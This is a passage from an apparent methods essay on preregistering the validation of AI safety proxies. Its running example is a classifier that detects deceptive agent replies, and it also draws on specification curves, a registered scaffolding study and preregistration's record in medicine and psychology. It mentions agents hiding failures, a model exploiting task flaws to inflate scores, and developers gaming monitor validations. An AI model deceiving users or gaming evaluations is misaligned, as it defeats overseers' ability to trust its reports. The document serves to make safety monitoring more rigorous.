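The developer can count misleading statements as deception or leave them out, keep or drop the disputed transcripts, and keep or drop the repeated runs. They can count unreadable scores as misses, exclude them from the test, or count them as flags on the grounds that a person would review them. They can also keep the threshold or lower it slightly, which catches four more transcripts in the last group and raises the false-positive rate from 5% to 7%. These choices give 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 48 analyses. Here are six of them.

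| Analysis | Caught | Sensitivity | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything kept, unreadable scores count as misses | 170 of 200 | 85.0% | Fail |
| The same, without repeated runs | 150 of 180 | 83.3% | Fail |
| Everything kept except unreadable scores | 170 of 192 | 88.5% | Fail |
| Disputed transcripts dropped too | 164 of 180 | 91.1% | Pass |
| Misleading statements dropped too | 152 of 160 | 95.0% | Pass |
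| Threshold lowered too | 156 of 160 | 97.5% | Pass |

Across all 48, sensitivity ranges from 83.3% to 97.6%, and 31 analyses pass.

The developer doesn't need to run them all to get a pass. A conscientious developer who sees 85% reads the 30 misses, finds that eight had no readable score, and removes them as a technical fault. Several others have disputed labels, so the developer drops every disputed transcript, including the ones the classifier got right. The result is 91.1%, and each step has a good reason. If the first result had been 92%, the developer would probably have stopped there and kept the disputed transcripts.

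A developer who had listed all 48 analyses in advance could apply the Bonferroni correction. The margin for a single test on 200 transcripts is 9.6 points. The correction would widen it to between 13.7 and 16.4 points, depending on how many transcripts each analysis keeps. Without such a list, nobody knows how many analyses to correct for.

### Why cheap experiments make it worse

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) lists 31 kinds of choice that researchers make in studies that use AI agents as experimental subjects. Some are familiar from psychology, such as exclusion rules and the choice of statistical test. Others are specific to AI: the model and its version, the randomness setting, how many words or turns the agent may use, its memory and tools, the order of its instructions, and whether to retry a failed response. A developer who stages deceptive behaviour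 to test a proxy also faces most of these choices.

The economist John Horton and colleagues have argued that preregistration has little point when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro draws the opposite conclusion. Experiments on people leave many choices open, but the expense of recruiting participants limits how many versions anyone tries. Standard machine-learning benchmarks are cheap to rerun, but their test cases and metrics are fixed. Experiments on AI agents are both cheap and flexible, so a researcher can try hundreds of versions without mentioning them in the paper.

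Low cost also makes it easier for critics to check the work, so some researchers think publishing the code is enough. Vaccaro replies that published code reproduces only the final version, and that reviewers rarely have the time or money to try the alternatives. For safety proxies, the cost of trying an alternative depends on the fork. Rescoring 400 transcripts under a new exclusion rule costs nothing and relabelling them with an AI judge costs little, but having people relabel them is still expensive enough to discourage a casual search.

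To illustrate the danger, Vaccaro tested whether language models show anchoring, the human tendency to shift estimates towards an arbitrary number. The simulation crossed nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the anchor and a plausible answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers, giving 2,430 specifications. On an index where zero means no anchoring and people typically score 0.3 to 0.6, the results ranged from strongly negative to above 1.0. Depending on the specifications chosen, a researcher could report robust anchoring, no anchoring or the reverse effect. They could even pick three models from different families that happened to agree and present the agreement as a robustness check.

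The range of results makes the answer look more arbitrary than it is. Only the outlier rule is strictly a choice about analysis. The models and questions may really differ in how much anchoring they produce, in which case the variation is partly a finding about AI. Vaccaro calls the simulation illustrative and takes no position on whether models anchor. Still, the simulation shows that a result from one specification is a poor guide to the results of the others.

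### Specification curves

Instead of choosing one analysis, a researcher can run every reasonable one and show all the results. This is called multiverse analysis. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015), in *Specification Curve*, describe a version with three steps:

1. List the decisions and the reasonable options for each, then form every combination that is valid and not redundant.
2. Run them all and plot the estimates from lowest to highest, with a grid underneath that marks the choices behind each one.
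3. Test the whole set together. In an experiment, this means shuffling the treatment labels many times, rerunning every specification each time, and checking how often chance produces a curve as extreme as the real one.

They applied it to a study reporting that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people. Five decisions, such as which storms to leave out and how to measure femininity, gave 1,728 specifications. The estimates ranged from one fewer death to twelve more. Most pointed in the direction the study had reported, but only 37 (about 2%) were also significant, no more than chance would produce. Critics had published four letters, each defending a different specification. Readers didn't need to decide who was right, because changing almost any arbitrary choice in the original analysis also made the effect non-significant.

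For the deception classifier, the grid under the curve would show which forks matter most. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), which describes an automated audit of published studies, calculates how often a result survives under each option of a fork and subtracts the lowest rate from the highest. If a pass counts as survival, the classifier survives in 4 of 16 analyses when unreadable scores count as misses and in 14 of 16 when they count as flags, a difference of 63 percentage points. The difference is 38 points for the fork over misleading statements and 13 for the fork over repeated runs. How the eight transcripts with no readable score are counted therefore affects the verdict more than the definition of deception does, so it would be worth fixing the fault that caused them before debating the other forks.

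Language models can now generate the specifications, which used to take a lot of manual work. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), a model played analysts with opposing beliefs about immigration and support for welfare, all using the same survey data. Analyses based on the number of immigrants already in a country mostly gave negative conclusions, while those based on new arrivals mostly gave positive ones. The opposing analysts also tended to make different choices. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) reports that explicitly encouraging AI analysts to search for a result moved their conclusions far more than giving them prior beliefs did, and that screening by an AI auditor reduced the effect but didn't remove it. A developer can therefore produce a wide specification curve with little manual work, but can also steer it with the prompt.

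### Who chooses the specifications?

Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, object that the options are often not equally good. If there are five decisions with two options each, and only one option per decision is justified, then only one of the 32 specifications is sound. The other 31 can hide a real effect or, for a safety proxy, a real failure. They recommend including alternatives in the same curve only when there is good reason to consider them equivalent. When one option is clearly better, the researcher should use it, and when nobody knows which is better, the curve is only exploratory.

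Some alternative analyses also address different questions. "Does the classifier catch lies?" and "Does it catch lies and misleading statements?" can have different correct answers, so the spread between their results doesn't measure uncertainty about either answer.

Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman point out in *What's a multiverse good for anyway?* that each researcher may therefore end up with a different multiverse. One team ran a specification curve on teenagers' well-being and use of digital technology and concluded that any link was small. Critics ran their own curve on the same datasets, focused on girls and social media, and found a substantial link. Rohrer and colleagues also warn against treating the share of specifications that agree as a probability. Passing 31 of 48 analyses doesn't make the classifier 65% likely to be good enough, because adding another doubtful option to the list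 would change the share without adding evidence.

Whether the classifier passes depends on which of the 48 analyses a company selects. Suppose the company's product lets a reply through when the classifier gives no readable score, and its policy forbids misleading users as well as lying to them. The company then has to count unreadable scores as misses and misleading statements as deception, and it should exclude repeated runs because they aren't independent. The four remaining analyses all fail, with sensitivities between 83.3% and 88.1%. A second company sends unreadable cases to a human reviewer and promises only that its model won't state falsehoods. Its four remaining analyses all pass, with sensitivities between 91.3% and 97.3%. Each company has good reasons for its selection, but a developer who has already seen the 48 results can find equally good reasons for whichever policy gives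 a pass.

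## Preregistering the validation of a safety proxy

A developer can choose which of the 48 analyses counts before anyone scores the classifier. Preregistration means writing down the hypothesis, the data to be used and the analysis before seeing the outcomes, and filing the document where outsiders can check its date. Psychologists, economists and medical researchers often do this through websites such as the Open Science Framework (OSF) and AsPredicted, which time-stamp each plan and let researchers keep it private until they are ready to release it. AI conferences don't require preregistration (Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams, 2025, *Reproducibility*), although NeurIPS, one of the largest, hosted workshops on it in 2020 and 2021.

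An analysis is confirmatory if the researcher specified it before seeing the outcomes, and exploratory if they thought of it afterwards. Only a confirmatory analysis has the error rate that its formula gives, but exploratory findings can still be true and useful. For example, if the developer reads through the classifier's errors and notices that it missed 8 of the 20 misleading statements, they should report this pattern as a hypothesis worth testing on new transcripts.

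In a registered report, a journal's reviewers also judge the plan before the researcher collects any data, and the journal agrees to publish the study whatever the results. In a company, the people who decide on deployment could similarly approve the validation plan in advance and commit to what they will do if the proxy passes or fails.

### What registration adds to a holdout

A holdout keeps the data unseen while the developer builds the proxy, and a registration fixes what the developer will do with those data. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) explains why the holdout alone is not enough, using a study that predicted how many times people would re-post a social media message. The model predicted whether a message would get at least ten re-posts with close to 100% accuracy. With the same data and specification, it explained only about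 35% of the variation in the number of re-posts. Few messages get at least ten re-posts, so a model can be right nearly every time by predicting that none will.

A researcher could discover which task makes the model look better without touching the holdout, because the training and development data show the same contrast. One clean test on the holdout would then accurately measure performance on a task chosen for its favorable result. Similarly, the developer of a deception classifier could see on development data that it detects misleading statements poorly, then drop them from the definition of deception.

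Hofman and colleagues propose registering twice, once before any training and once before the test. The first registration states the research question, the outcome to predict, the inputs, how the researcher will build the training and test sets, the metrics and the baselines. A single registration before training would have to fix the type of model too early. *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling*, a blog post about the proposal, calls this needlessly restrictive when the aim is prediction and any model that works will do.

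Before the first registration, researchers may check the data for missing or miscoded values, but not for correlations between the inputs and the outcome. A probe's developer could count the transcripts and measure their length, but couldn't yet look for activations that differ between honest and deceptive transcripts.

Two recent proposals for AI evaluations also include early registration. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) has a checklist item on whether the evaluators publicly registered their design, including the criteria for selecting and excluding tasks, before they built the evaluation. In *PREP-Eval*, Carro, Burnell and colleagues place registration after three planning stages and before the evaluation. Their protocol lets evaluators revise the plan if they document and justify the changes.

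### What the registration has to fix

Most of Vaccaro's template for experiments on AI agents also applies to safety proxies. Researchers use it to record exact model versions, settings and prompts, the history of pilot tests, the rules for excluding responses, the primary outcome, the statistical test and the decision rule. For a safety proxy, the registration must also identify the proxy and define the true constraint.

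A proxy is locked when its weights, preprocessing and threshold are final. The developer can prove that nothing changed by registering a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the proxy's files, which changes if anyone alters them. The hash should cover everything that can affect a verdict, including the code that shortens long conversations. A probe also depends on the model whose activations it reads, so the registration must name that model's version.

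A developer can't hash a classifier that runs on another company's servers, and the provider may change the classifier's behaviour without changing its name. Vaccaro recommends recording the version and access date, and keeping complete logs of inputs and outputs. The preregistration also has to include the prompt word for word.

The definition of the true constraint should be precise enough for labellers to apply without asking the developer. If people do the labelling, the registration specifies the number of labellers, what they see and who settles disagreements. If an AI judge does it, the registration specifies the judge's version and prompt, and how to handle its refusals. The labels should be final before anyone runs the proxy.

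Exclusion rules can change a result substantially even when they are well justified. METR, an independent evaluator, first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Human reviewers found that some of its successes came from exploiting flaws in the tasks, and disqualifying these cut the estimate to about 6 hours. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) uses this example to argue that reports should disclose such adjustments. A developer can go further and preregister what will disqualify a case and who will make that decision without knowing the proxy's result.

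The registration for a detector of jailbreaks or other attacks also needs to state an attack budget. OpenAI cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which raising a model's token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved its performance on hacking exercises by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. A detector that resists an hour of attacks may fail after a week of them, so a claim that it is robust means little unless it states how much effort went into the attacks.

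Finally, the developer lists every earlier look at the validation cases and every version tried. Vaccaro gives the example of a researcher who tests fifteen prompts before registering one. This is often a legitimate part of designing an experiment, but the researcher may have chosen the prompt because it produced the expected result, so readers need to know about the earlier tests.

A developer can run the whole validation, see a favorable result and only then register it. Vaccaro's template asks researchers to attest that they haven't begun collecting data, which makes lying riskier but not impossible. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) offers a stronger guarantee. On 25 March 2026, its authors registered their datasets, eleven configurations, exclusion rules and thresholds for testing language models that four companies had not yet released, so the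 researchers couldn't have run the analysis beforehand. Six eligible models later came out.

A developer could likewise register a validation on conversations from the next version of the monitored model, but a poor result might then reflect distribution shift as well as a poor proxy.

### A worked registration

Suppose the developer has used the old holdout of 400 transcripts to improve the deception classifier, so those transcripts now count as development data. The company will let the classifier block replies automatically if it catches more than 80% of deceptive transcripts and flags fewer than 1% of honest ones. The company chose the 1% limit because its reviewers can handle about 1,000 false alarms per 100,000 conversations. A short registration could read as follows.

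| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Locked proxy | Version 7, with a hash covering its weights, preprocessing code and threshold, and the version of the monitored model |
| True constraint | The agent tells the user something that its action log contradicts, or hides a failure that affects the user's request |
| Sampling | Office tasks written after the lock, one transcript per task, with no template from the training or development data |
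| Labelling | Two people label each transcript without seeing its score, and a third settles disagreements |
| Exclusions | Only transcripts in which the task software crashed, removed before scoring |
| Unreadable scores | A miss if the transcript is deceptive, a false alarm if it is honest |
| Primary metrics | Sensitivity and false-positive rate at the locked threshold |
| Sample size | 83 deceptive and 299 honest transcripts |
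| Stopping rule | Keep the first 83 and the first 299 that qualify, score them all once, then collect no more |
| Decision rule | Pass if the classifier catches at least 73 of the 83 and flags none of the 299 |
| Earlier looks | None at these transcripts; six earlier versions scored on the old 400 |
| After a failure | No automatic blocking; publish the result; a new attempt needs a new registration and new transcripts |

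The developer expects a true sensitivity of about 90% and wants an 80% chance of showing that it exceeds 80%. With a 5% risk of passing a classifier whose sensitivity is only 80%, the usual formula gives

n = [ (1.645 × √(0.8 × 0.2) + 0.842 × √(0.9 × 0.1)) / (0.9 − 0.8) ]² ≈ 83

The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 are the distances, in standard deviations, that leave 5% and 20% of a bell curve in one tail. The formula is an approximation, but exact binomial probabilities agree with it. A classifier with 80% sensitivity catches at least 73 of 83 only 4.1% of the time, whereas one with 90% sensitivity does so 79.5% of the time.

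The calculation behind Kaur's 299 clean prompts applies to the false-positive rate. A classifier that flags 1% of honest transcripts will flag none in a sample of 299 just under 5% of the time.

The classifier has to pass both tests, so the developer doesn't need a Bonferroni correction. If it breaks either limit, its chance of passing is at most 5%.

Good classifiers often fail the zero-error rule. A classifier that flags one honest transcript in a thousand passes this part 74% of the time. At one in two hundred, half the permitted rate, it passes only 22% of the time. A classifier with a true sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1% has only a 59% chance of passing both parts. If the developer can collect 473 honest transcripts, the rule can allow one error at the same 5% risk, which raises that chance to 73%.

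The developer has to choose between these rules before scoring. Suppose they plan for 299 transcripts, see one false alarm, and then collect another 174 to use the more lenient rule. A classifier with a 1% false-positive rate now has two ways to pass, and its chance of passing rises from 5% to 7.6%.

Kaur also recommends registering the categories of harm and the failure rate that the test should be able to detect. This can make a validation much larger. To make the same sensitivity claim separately for five kinds of deception, the developer needs 83 transcripts of each kind, or 415 in total. Even if the true sensitivity is 90% for every kind, the chance that all five tests pass is only 32%, so the developer would probably want more than 83 of each.

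A failure doesn't prove that the classifier is bad. If it catches 72 of the 83, its observed sensitivity is 87%, but the sample hasn't ruled out a true sensitivity of 80%. If the preregistration doesn't say what follows a failure, a company that wants to deploy could call this result "inconclusive but encouraging" and go ahead. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, guards against such reinterpretation by specifying in advance what its abstract will say for different possible results.

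After a failure, the new transcripts become development data, as the old 400 did. *Aegix Pulse* (2026), a study of a system for generating personalised content, followed the same rule. It also limited the number of changes to the system and recorded every failed attempt, so readers can account for repeated testing.

### Reward models

Tests such as RewardBench measure a reward model's pairwise accuracy, the share of response pairs that it ranks correctly. A reward model can do well on these tests and still fail when used to train a language model, so pairwise accuracy is only a screening test. The primary outcome should be how the language model behaves after training. People, or a judge that had no part in building the reward model, should assess that behaviour against the true constraint.

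The registration then has to cover the training as well, including the starting model, the training method, the number of steps, the strength of any penalty for drifting from the starting model, and the checkpoint to evaluate. If the developer can pick the checkpoint afterwards, they can pick one from just before the behaviour got worse. The reward model has to stay locked throughout training unless the registration specifies a schedule for updating it, in which case the test covers the whole procedure instead of one reward model.

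Training runs that differ only in their random starting point can produce models that behave differently, so even thousands of responses from one run are evidence about that run alone. A developer might register three runs and test each final model on 500 new prompts, with one response per prompt. If the aim is to keep deceptive responses below 2%, the developer could require that each model give at most four. A model that responds deceptively 2% of the time would have about a 3% chance of meeting that requirement.

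### A registered study with 60,112 evaluations

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) reports a study, registered on OSF, that tests whether safety scores hold when a language model works inside a scaffold, the software that organises its calls and tools. The study measures language models rather than a safety proxy, but Gringras had to make many of the same choices. Six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, answered 2,617 test questions about social bias, common misconceptions, unnecessary refusals and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds.

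That design gives 62,808 responses. Gringras excluded 2,696 and analysed 60,112. The largest group of exclusions was 2,000 sycophancy responses for which the provider had served Gemini 2.5 Pro instead of Gemini 3 Pro. Naming a model version in a registration is of little use unless somebody checks which version produced the responses.

Software scored 80.7% of the responses by matching multiple-choice answers to a key. An AI judge scored the rest. Gringras first removed traces of the scaffold, the reasoning and the model's identity from those responses. This blinding kept the judge from favouring a particular model or set-up.

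| Scaffold | How it works | Change in safe responses | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | The model reasons in steps and can use simple tools | −0.8 points | −1.2 to −0.2 |
| Multi-agent | A second copy of the model criticises the draft, and the first may revise it once | −0.8 points | −1.5 to −0.2 |
| Map-reduce | The model splits the question into parts, answers them separately and combines the answers | −7.3 points | −8.1 to −6.4 |

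Gringras had registered an equivalence margin of 2 points either way, reasoning that a smaller difference wouldn't plausibly affect a decision to deploy. A scaffold passes the equivalence test if its whole 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin. ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold both passed, so their effects, though statistically significant, were too small to matter. Registering the margin was important because neither scaffold would have passed with a margin of 1 point.

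Few safety holdouts are large enough for an equivalence test. If two versions of the deception classifier disagree on 5% of 400 transcripts, the 90% interval for the difference in accuracy extends about 1.8 points either way. The developer could then show equivalence within 2 points only if the versions had almost exactly the same accuracy on the holdout.

The averages also hide large differences. The multi-agent scaffold lowered scores on the bias questions by 7.6 points and raised them on the misconception questions by 4.1. Under map-reduce, Opus 4.6's rate of resisting sycophancy fell by 16.8 points, while Llama 4's rose by 18.8. Registering an average keeps the researcher from choosing a more favorable number later, but it doesn't make the average informative. A developer who cares about every kind of deception should register a minimum score for each.

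Much of the loss under map-reduce comes from how it was measured. The scaffold usually dropped the multiple-choice options when it split up a question. When Gringras restored them on 200 questions, four of the five models tested recovered between 40% and 91% of the loss, and the fifth, Llama 4, recovered none.

The plan listed 29 choices that could affect the results, from the judge model to where software cuts off long responses. In the primary specification curve, Gringras varied only three of them, giving 18 analyses. Map-reduce lowered safety in all 18, which is reassuring about those three choices but is little evidence about the other 26.

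The scoring rule mattered most. Gringras had registered the AI judge, but an earlier version of the paper used software that looked for keywords typical of refusals. The two methods agreed poorly. Compared with the judge, the keyword rule would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings. It turned a 3.6-point rise for DeepSeek V3.2 on borderline requests into a 14.2-point fall, and put the share of intermediate calls that revealed information at 39.3% instead of 4.4%. Registration didn't prevent this change of method, but it meant Gringras could return to a scoring rule that nobody had chosen for its results.

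The prediction that the multi-agent scaffold would reduce sycophancy held, but the other three registered predictions about particular benchmarks did not. Without registration, a researcher could have left those three out of the paper.

### When the plan turns out to be wrong

Gringras registered 500 questions as a test of sycophancy, but they asked for facts about AI instead, such as whether the model uses self-attention, a standard component of language models. Gringras noticed this after data collection had begun, registered an addendum with 500 questions from the sycophancy part of the same collection, and kept the original questions as a control unrelated to safety. The paper reports both sets. If Gringras had replaced the questions without saying so, readers couldn't have ruled out that the first set had produced an unwelcome result.

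The study's other departures from the plan vary in how much they weaken the evidence.

| Registered | What happened | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Five models | Gringras added Mistral Large 2 before unblinding | Low risk, because the results couldn't have guided the choice |
| A regression with a separate term for each question | Gringras used a simpler regression that allows for repeated questions | Readers can't compare the two, because the paper has no matching registered analysis |
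| Up to 2,048 tokens of output for scaffolds | A configuration error set the limit at 1,024 | Some responses may have been too short |
| 1,000 to 2,000 specifications | Gringras ran 18, plus 384 exploratory ones | Less evidence of robustness than planned |
| New questions for a follow-up study | All 600 were already in the main dataset | Gringras reports the follow-up as descriptive only |

A registration can't correct a bug in the scoring code. In a side experiment, Gringras's software sometimes read the pronoun "I" as the answer to a multiple-choice question, which contributed to a 48-point gap between two scaffolds. Gringras found the bug by reading the raw responses, and fixing it reduced the gap to 15 points. Developers should test the scoring code on development data before they register it.

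Vaccaro accepts deviations if the researcher discloses and justifies them. How much a deviation weakens the evidence depends mainly on what the researcher had seen when they made it. Gringras also ran an experiment comparing multiple-choice with open-ended questions, and fixed its design before collecting the data. But the idea for it came from the main results, so Gringras labels it exploratory.

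The same test applies to the deception classifier. Suppose the labellers find after 50 transcripts that the definition doesn't cover an agent that reports a half-finished task as done. Nobody has seen a score yet, so the developer can file a dated amendment, have the 50 transcripts relabelled, and still call the validation confirmatory. If the developer finds the same gap while reading the classifier's misses, the registered result stands. They can report the corrected analysis next to it as exploratory, and use the new definition in the next registration.

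## What preregistration has and has not achieved

Gringras disclosed the departures from the plan, so readers can judge each one. Many researchers who preregister don't disclose theirs. Medicine and psychology adopted preregistration well before anyone proposed it for safety proxies, and their record is mixed.

### Heart-disease trials before and after 2000

ClinicalTrials.gov, the US registry of medical trials, opened in 2000. Researchers who register there must declare which outcome will count as the main result. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) compared 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI).

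| | Published before 2000 | Published in 2000 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 30 | 25 |
| Registered before publication | 0 | 25 |
| Significant benefit on the primary outcome | 17 (57%) | 2 (8%) |
| No significant effect | 12 | 22 |
| Significant harm | 1 | 1 |

In 12 of the 25 later trials, researchers found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. Kaplan and Irvin suggest that, without a declared primary outcome, researchers might have presented these trials as successes, and the later trials would have looked much like the earlier ones. Some of the 12 benefits may be real, and others may have appeared by chance because researchers tested many measures.

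Kaplan and Irvin could rule out some other explanations. Placebo comparisons were about as common in both periods, and researchers nearly always publish trials this expensive, whatever the results. But ordinary heart care had also improved, which makes it harder for a new treatment to add anything, and the NHLBI had become more involved in running the trials. Kaplan and Irvin say they can't show cause, and because every later trial was registered and no earlier one was, the data can't separate the effect of registration from that of anything else that changed around 2000.

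The timing of registration is also less strict than it looks. A trial counted as registered if it was in the registry before publication, and the paper's table gives a start date before 2000 for 18 of the 25 later trials. Those teams may well have registered before seeing any results, but a registration date before publication doesn't prove it.

### Positive results in psychology

The largest difference in psychology comes from registered reports, which a journal accepts before the results exist. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, found that the results supported the paper's first hypothesis in 44% of 71 registered reports and 96% of 152 ordinary papers. Parapsychologists tried an early version of the format long before other psychologists, and Wiseman and Watt (2026), in *Study preregistration*, note that it too produced fewer significant results than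 ordinary articles.

In a registered report, researchers can't search for a significant analysis, and the journal can't reject the paper for a null result. Scheel and colleagues think one or both of these constraints plausibly explain much of the gap, but their comparison can't separate their effects. Researchers may also choose registered reports for hypotheses they already doubt.

Ordinary preregistration changes only what the researchers do, and its record is much weaker. Van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness of Preregistration in Psychology*, matched 193 preregistered studies with 193 similar ones that were not preregistered. The share of positive results was almost identical, at 69% and 68%, and effect sizes didn't differ significantly. The preregistered studies had larger samples, however, with an average of 960 participants against 537.

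Van den Akker and colleagues conclude that preregistration "did not appear to prevent P hacking". That is a fair summary, but their estimate is imprecise. The 99% confidence interval is compatible with preregistration lowering the share of positive results from 68% to about 55%, or raising it to about 79%. Vaccaro reads the wider literature more favourably, as early evidence that preregistration leads to smaller effects and more null results, but van den Akker and colleagues' matched comparison gives that reading little support.

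All these studies compare papers whose authors chose whether to preregister, or who worked at different times. People who preregister may be more careful anyway, which would make preregistration look better than it is. Their larger samples also detect more real effects, which could hide a fall in false positives. Measuring the effect of preregistration itself would require assigning it to research teams at random.

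### Vague plans and undisclosed changes

Preregistration may also have had little effect because many plans were vague, or because researchers didn't follow them. Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing dream to reality*, checked the first papers to earn a preregistration badge from the journal *Psychological Science*. They found 38 plans but had to set aside 11, four because they couldn't tell which document was the final plan and seven because the plans lacked basic details. Six of those seven didn't specify a statistical analysis.

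Of the remaining 27 studies, two followed the plan in every respect that Claesen and colleagues checked, and one disclosed all its departures. The other 24 had at least one departure that the paper didn't fully disclose. These were the most common kinds.

| Part of the plan | Studies that disclosed all changes | Studies with undisclosed changes |
|---|---|---|
| Sample size | 6 | 5 |
| Exclusion criteria | 5 | 12 |
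| Statistical analysis | 5 | 13 |

Some departures were trivial, such as when one team recruited 81 children instead of 80 and disclosed it. But Claesen and colleagues gave researchers the benefit of the doubt whenever a plan was too vague to contradict the paper, so their audit probably missed some changes.

Larger audits found similar problems. *The potential of preregistration in psychology* (van den Akker, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) examined 300 studies and found that plans often lacked detail, although researchers who used a more comprehensive template usually wrote better ones. *Selective Hypothesis Reporting in Psychology* compared 459 plans with the resulting articles and found that about half the studies omitted a registered hypothesis, more than half added a new one, and 18% reversed the direction of a prediction.

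Medicine has had longer to practise preregistration, but its published studies still often differ from their plans. *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023) combines 89 audits, nearly all of medical research. It estimates that 29% to 37% of studies have a primary outcome that differs from the plan, and 50% to 75% have a secondary outcome that does. Most of the audits didn't record whether the researchers had disclosed the change, so these figures aren't rates of misconduct.

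The direction of the changes is more worrying. *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes* covers trials in gastroenterology and liver disease. In 32 of 56 trials with a changed primary outcome, the change favoured a significant result. In 15 of those 32, the researchers had dropped a registered outcome that wasn't significant, and in 13 they had added a significant new one.

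Few reviewers or editors check a paper against its preregistration. *The Uptake of Preregistration* cites a study of 201 preregistered articles with public peer reviews, in which only 18% of reviewers or editors mentioned the preregistration. Reminding them may not be enough, because sending reviewers the registration details had no detectable effect in a trial at medical journals. A company that registers the validation of a safety proxy should make one person responsible for comparing the final report with the plan, line by line.

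### Objections and replies

The psychologist Aba Szollosi and colleagues have objected that preregistering a study doesn't improve a poor measure or a weak theory. A classifier that has learned only the style of staged lies can pass even a perfectly planned test made up of staged lies. Andrew Gelman accepts the point in a comment on Jessica Hullman's *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…* (2024), but replies that preregistration makes it harder to get impressive results from bad studies, so researchers have less reason to run them. For a safety proxy, that incentive works only if a failed validation has consequences for the developer, such as a delayed release.

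A precise plan can also be wrong. Researchers are usually allowed to change it if they disclose the change, and Willroth and Atherton (2024) provide a template for doing so. But in *Survey on attitudes and experiences regarding preregistration in psychological research*, 45% of psychologists who had never preregistered feared that departing from a plan would cost their study credibility, and 17% of those who had preregistered said this had happened to them. If a company treats every amendment as suspicious, its researchers will probably change their plans just as often but disclose fewer of the changes.

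Others worry that preregistration slows exploratory work. Vaccaro replies that researchers can explore as much as they like if they label the results as exploratory. They can also register a plan in stages, with rules for moving between them. For instance, if accuracy in a pilot is above 90%, the researchers switch to harder questions that they chose beforehand. Preregistration does add work, however. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams cite a survey in which researchers said that it could make projects longer and more stressful, although they still recommended it. A developer can limit the burden by registering only the validations that will decide whether to deploy a proxy.

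The most serious objection to preregistration is that researchers can write the plan after seeing the results. Late registration is common even where journals forbid it. *Is Mandatory Prospective Trial Registration Working to Prevent Publication of Unregistered Trials* examines five psychiatry journals that required advance registration. Of 160 registered trials, 61 were registered after they began, 30 of them at least a year late. Vaccaro answers that a dated record makes deception riskier and easier to detect. A recent retraction supports this, although it also shows how long detection can take.

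### The retraction of a paper on rigour

In 2023, Protzko and colleagues published a paper in *Nature Human Behaviour* on 16 new findings from four laboratories. They reported that 86% of replication attempts succeeded, compared with about 50% in earlier projects, and said this justified confidence in practices such as preregistration and large samples. In *The reforms are working*, the Center for Open Science presented the paper as evidence that rigorous methods could make findings replicable. The Center promotes preregistration, and its executive director co-wrote the paper.

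The paper stated that its analyses were preregistered, but outsiders who searched the project's public files couldn't find the plan. *Of course its preregistered just give me a sec* (2023) describes a 2018 document setting out an analysis that ended up in the paper's appendix, and a 2019 document listing exploratory analyses that the paper didn't use. The code for the main results appeared about a year after the 2019 document. In *Claims about scientific rigour require rigour*, Bak-Coleman and Devezer pointed out that the project had set out to study the decline effect, the idea that findings weaken as scientists keep investigating them, rather than replicability.

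After an investigation of more than seven months, the journal retracted the paper on 24 September 2024. Its reasons included the missing preregistration and "selection of outcome measures and analyses with knowledge of the data". *Science paper about importance of scientific rigor retracted* (Hill, 2024) reported that the researchers said they were embarrassed by their "elementary errors". Hullman, who reviewed the paper for the investigation, found that it also shifted between two meanings of "original discoveries", and that before publication, peer reviewers had raised the lack of detail about the pilot studies.

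The economist Alvin Roth took a more favourable view in *An own-goal in replication science* (2024), arguing that preregistration worked in one sense, because the dated files showed that the project had begun as something else. But it worked only because the files were public and a few people read them. If a company keeps its validation plans private, outsiders can't make the same check.

### What carries over to machine learning

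Machine-learning researchers have little experience with preregistration. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams describe the NeurIPS workshops on preregistration as small initiatives that attracted few submissions compared with the main conference. That suggests limited interest, but it doesn't show whether preregistered experiments were more reliable. There seems to be no published count of how often developers register AI safety evaluations. Gringras's study and the one registered before its language models came out are individual examples. By comparison, Vaccaro reports that ClinicalTrials.gov holds more than half a million entries.

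Secret trials are a bigger danger in machine learning than in medicine because experiments are so cheap. Nobody can quietly discard a heart trial that costs more than $500,000 a year and start again. Under the earlier plan, a classifier with a true sensitivity of only 80% has a 4.1% chance of passing the sensitivity test. But a developer could secretly run the test up to 20 times, with new transcripts each time, and register the plan only after a pass. That would raise the chance to 57%, and the registration's time stamp would not show the earlier attempts.

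AI systems also change faster than drugs. A heart drug is the same compound at the end of a ten-year trial, but a developer may replace the monitored model within months, and a result for a probe on the old model doesn't automatically apply to the new one. The developer can register one procedure for a series of versions, stating which changes require another validation, and then update only the version numbers and the transcripts. The new transcripts will usually cost far more than updating the registration.

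Finally, a developer has to act on failures the plan didn't cover. SANDS, one of the two later heart trials with a positive result, met its registered goal of improving the thickness of an artery wall. But the treatment didn't reduce deaths or cardiovascular events, and it caused significantly more adverse events. The investigators concluded that it might not benefit patients in the long run. If a deception classifier passes its registered test and then misses most lies about payments, the company should stop relying on it to catch those lies, even if the plan didn't mention payments.

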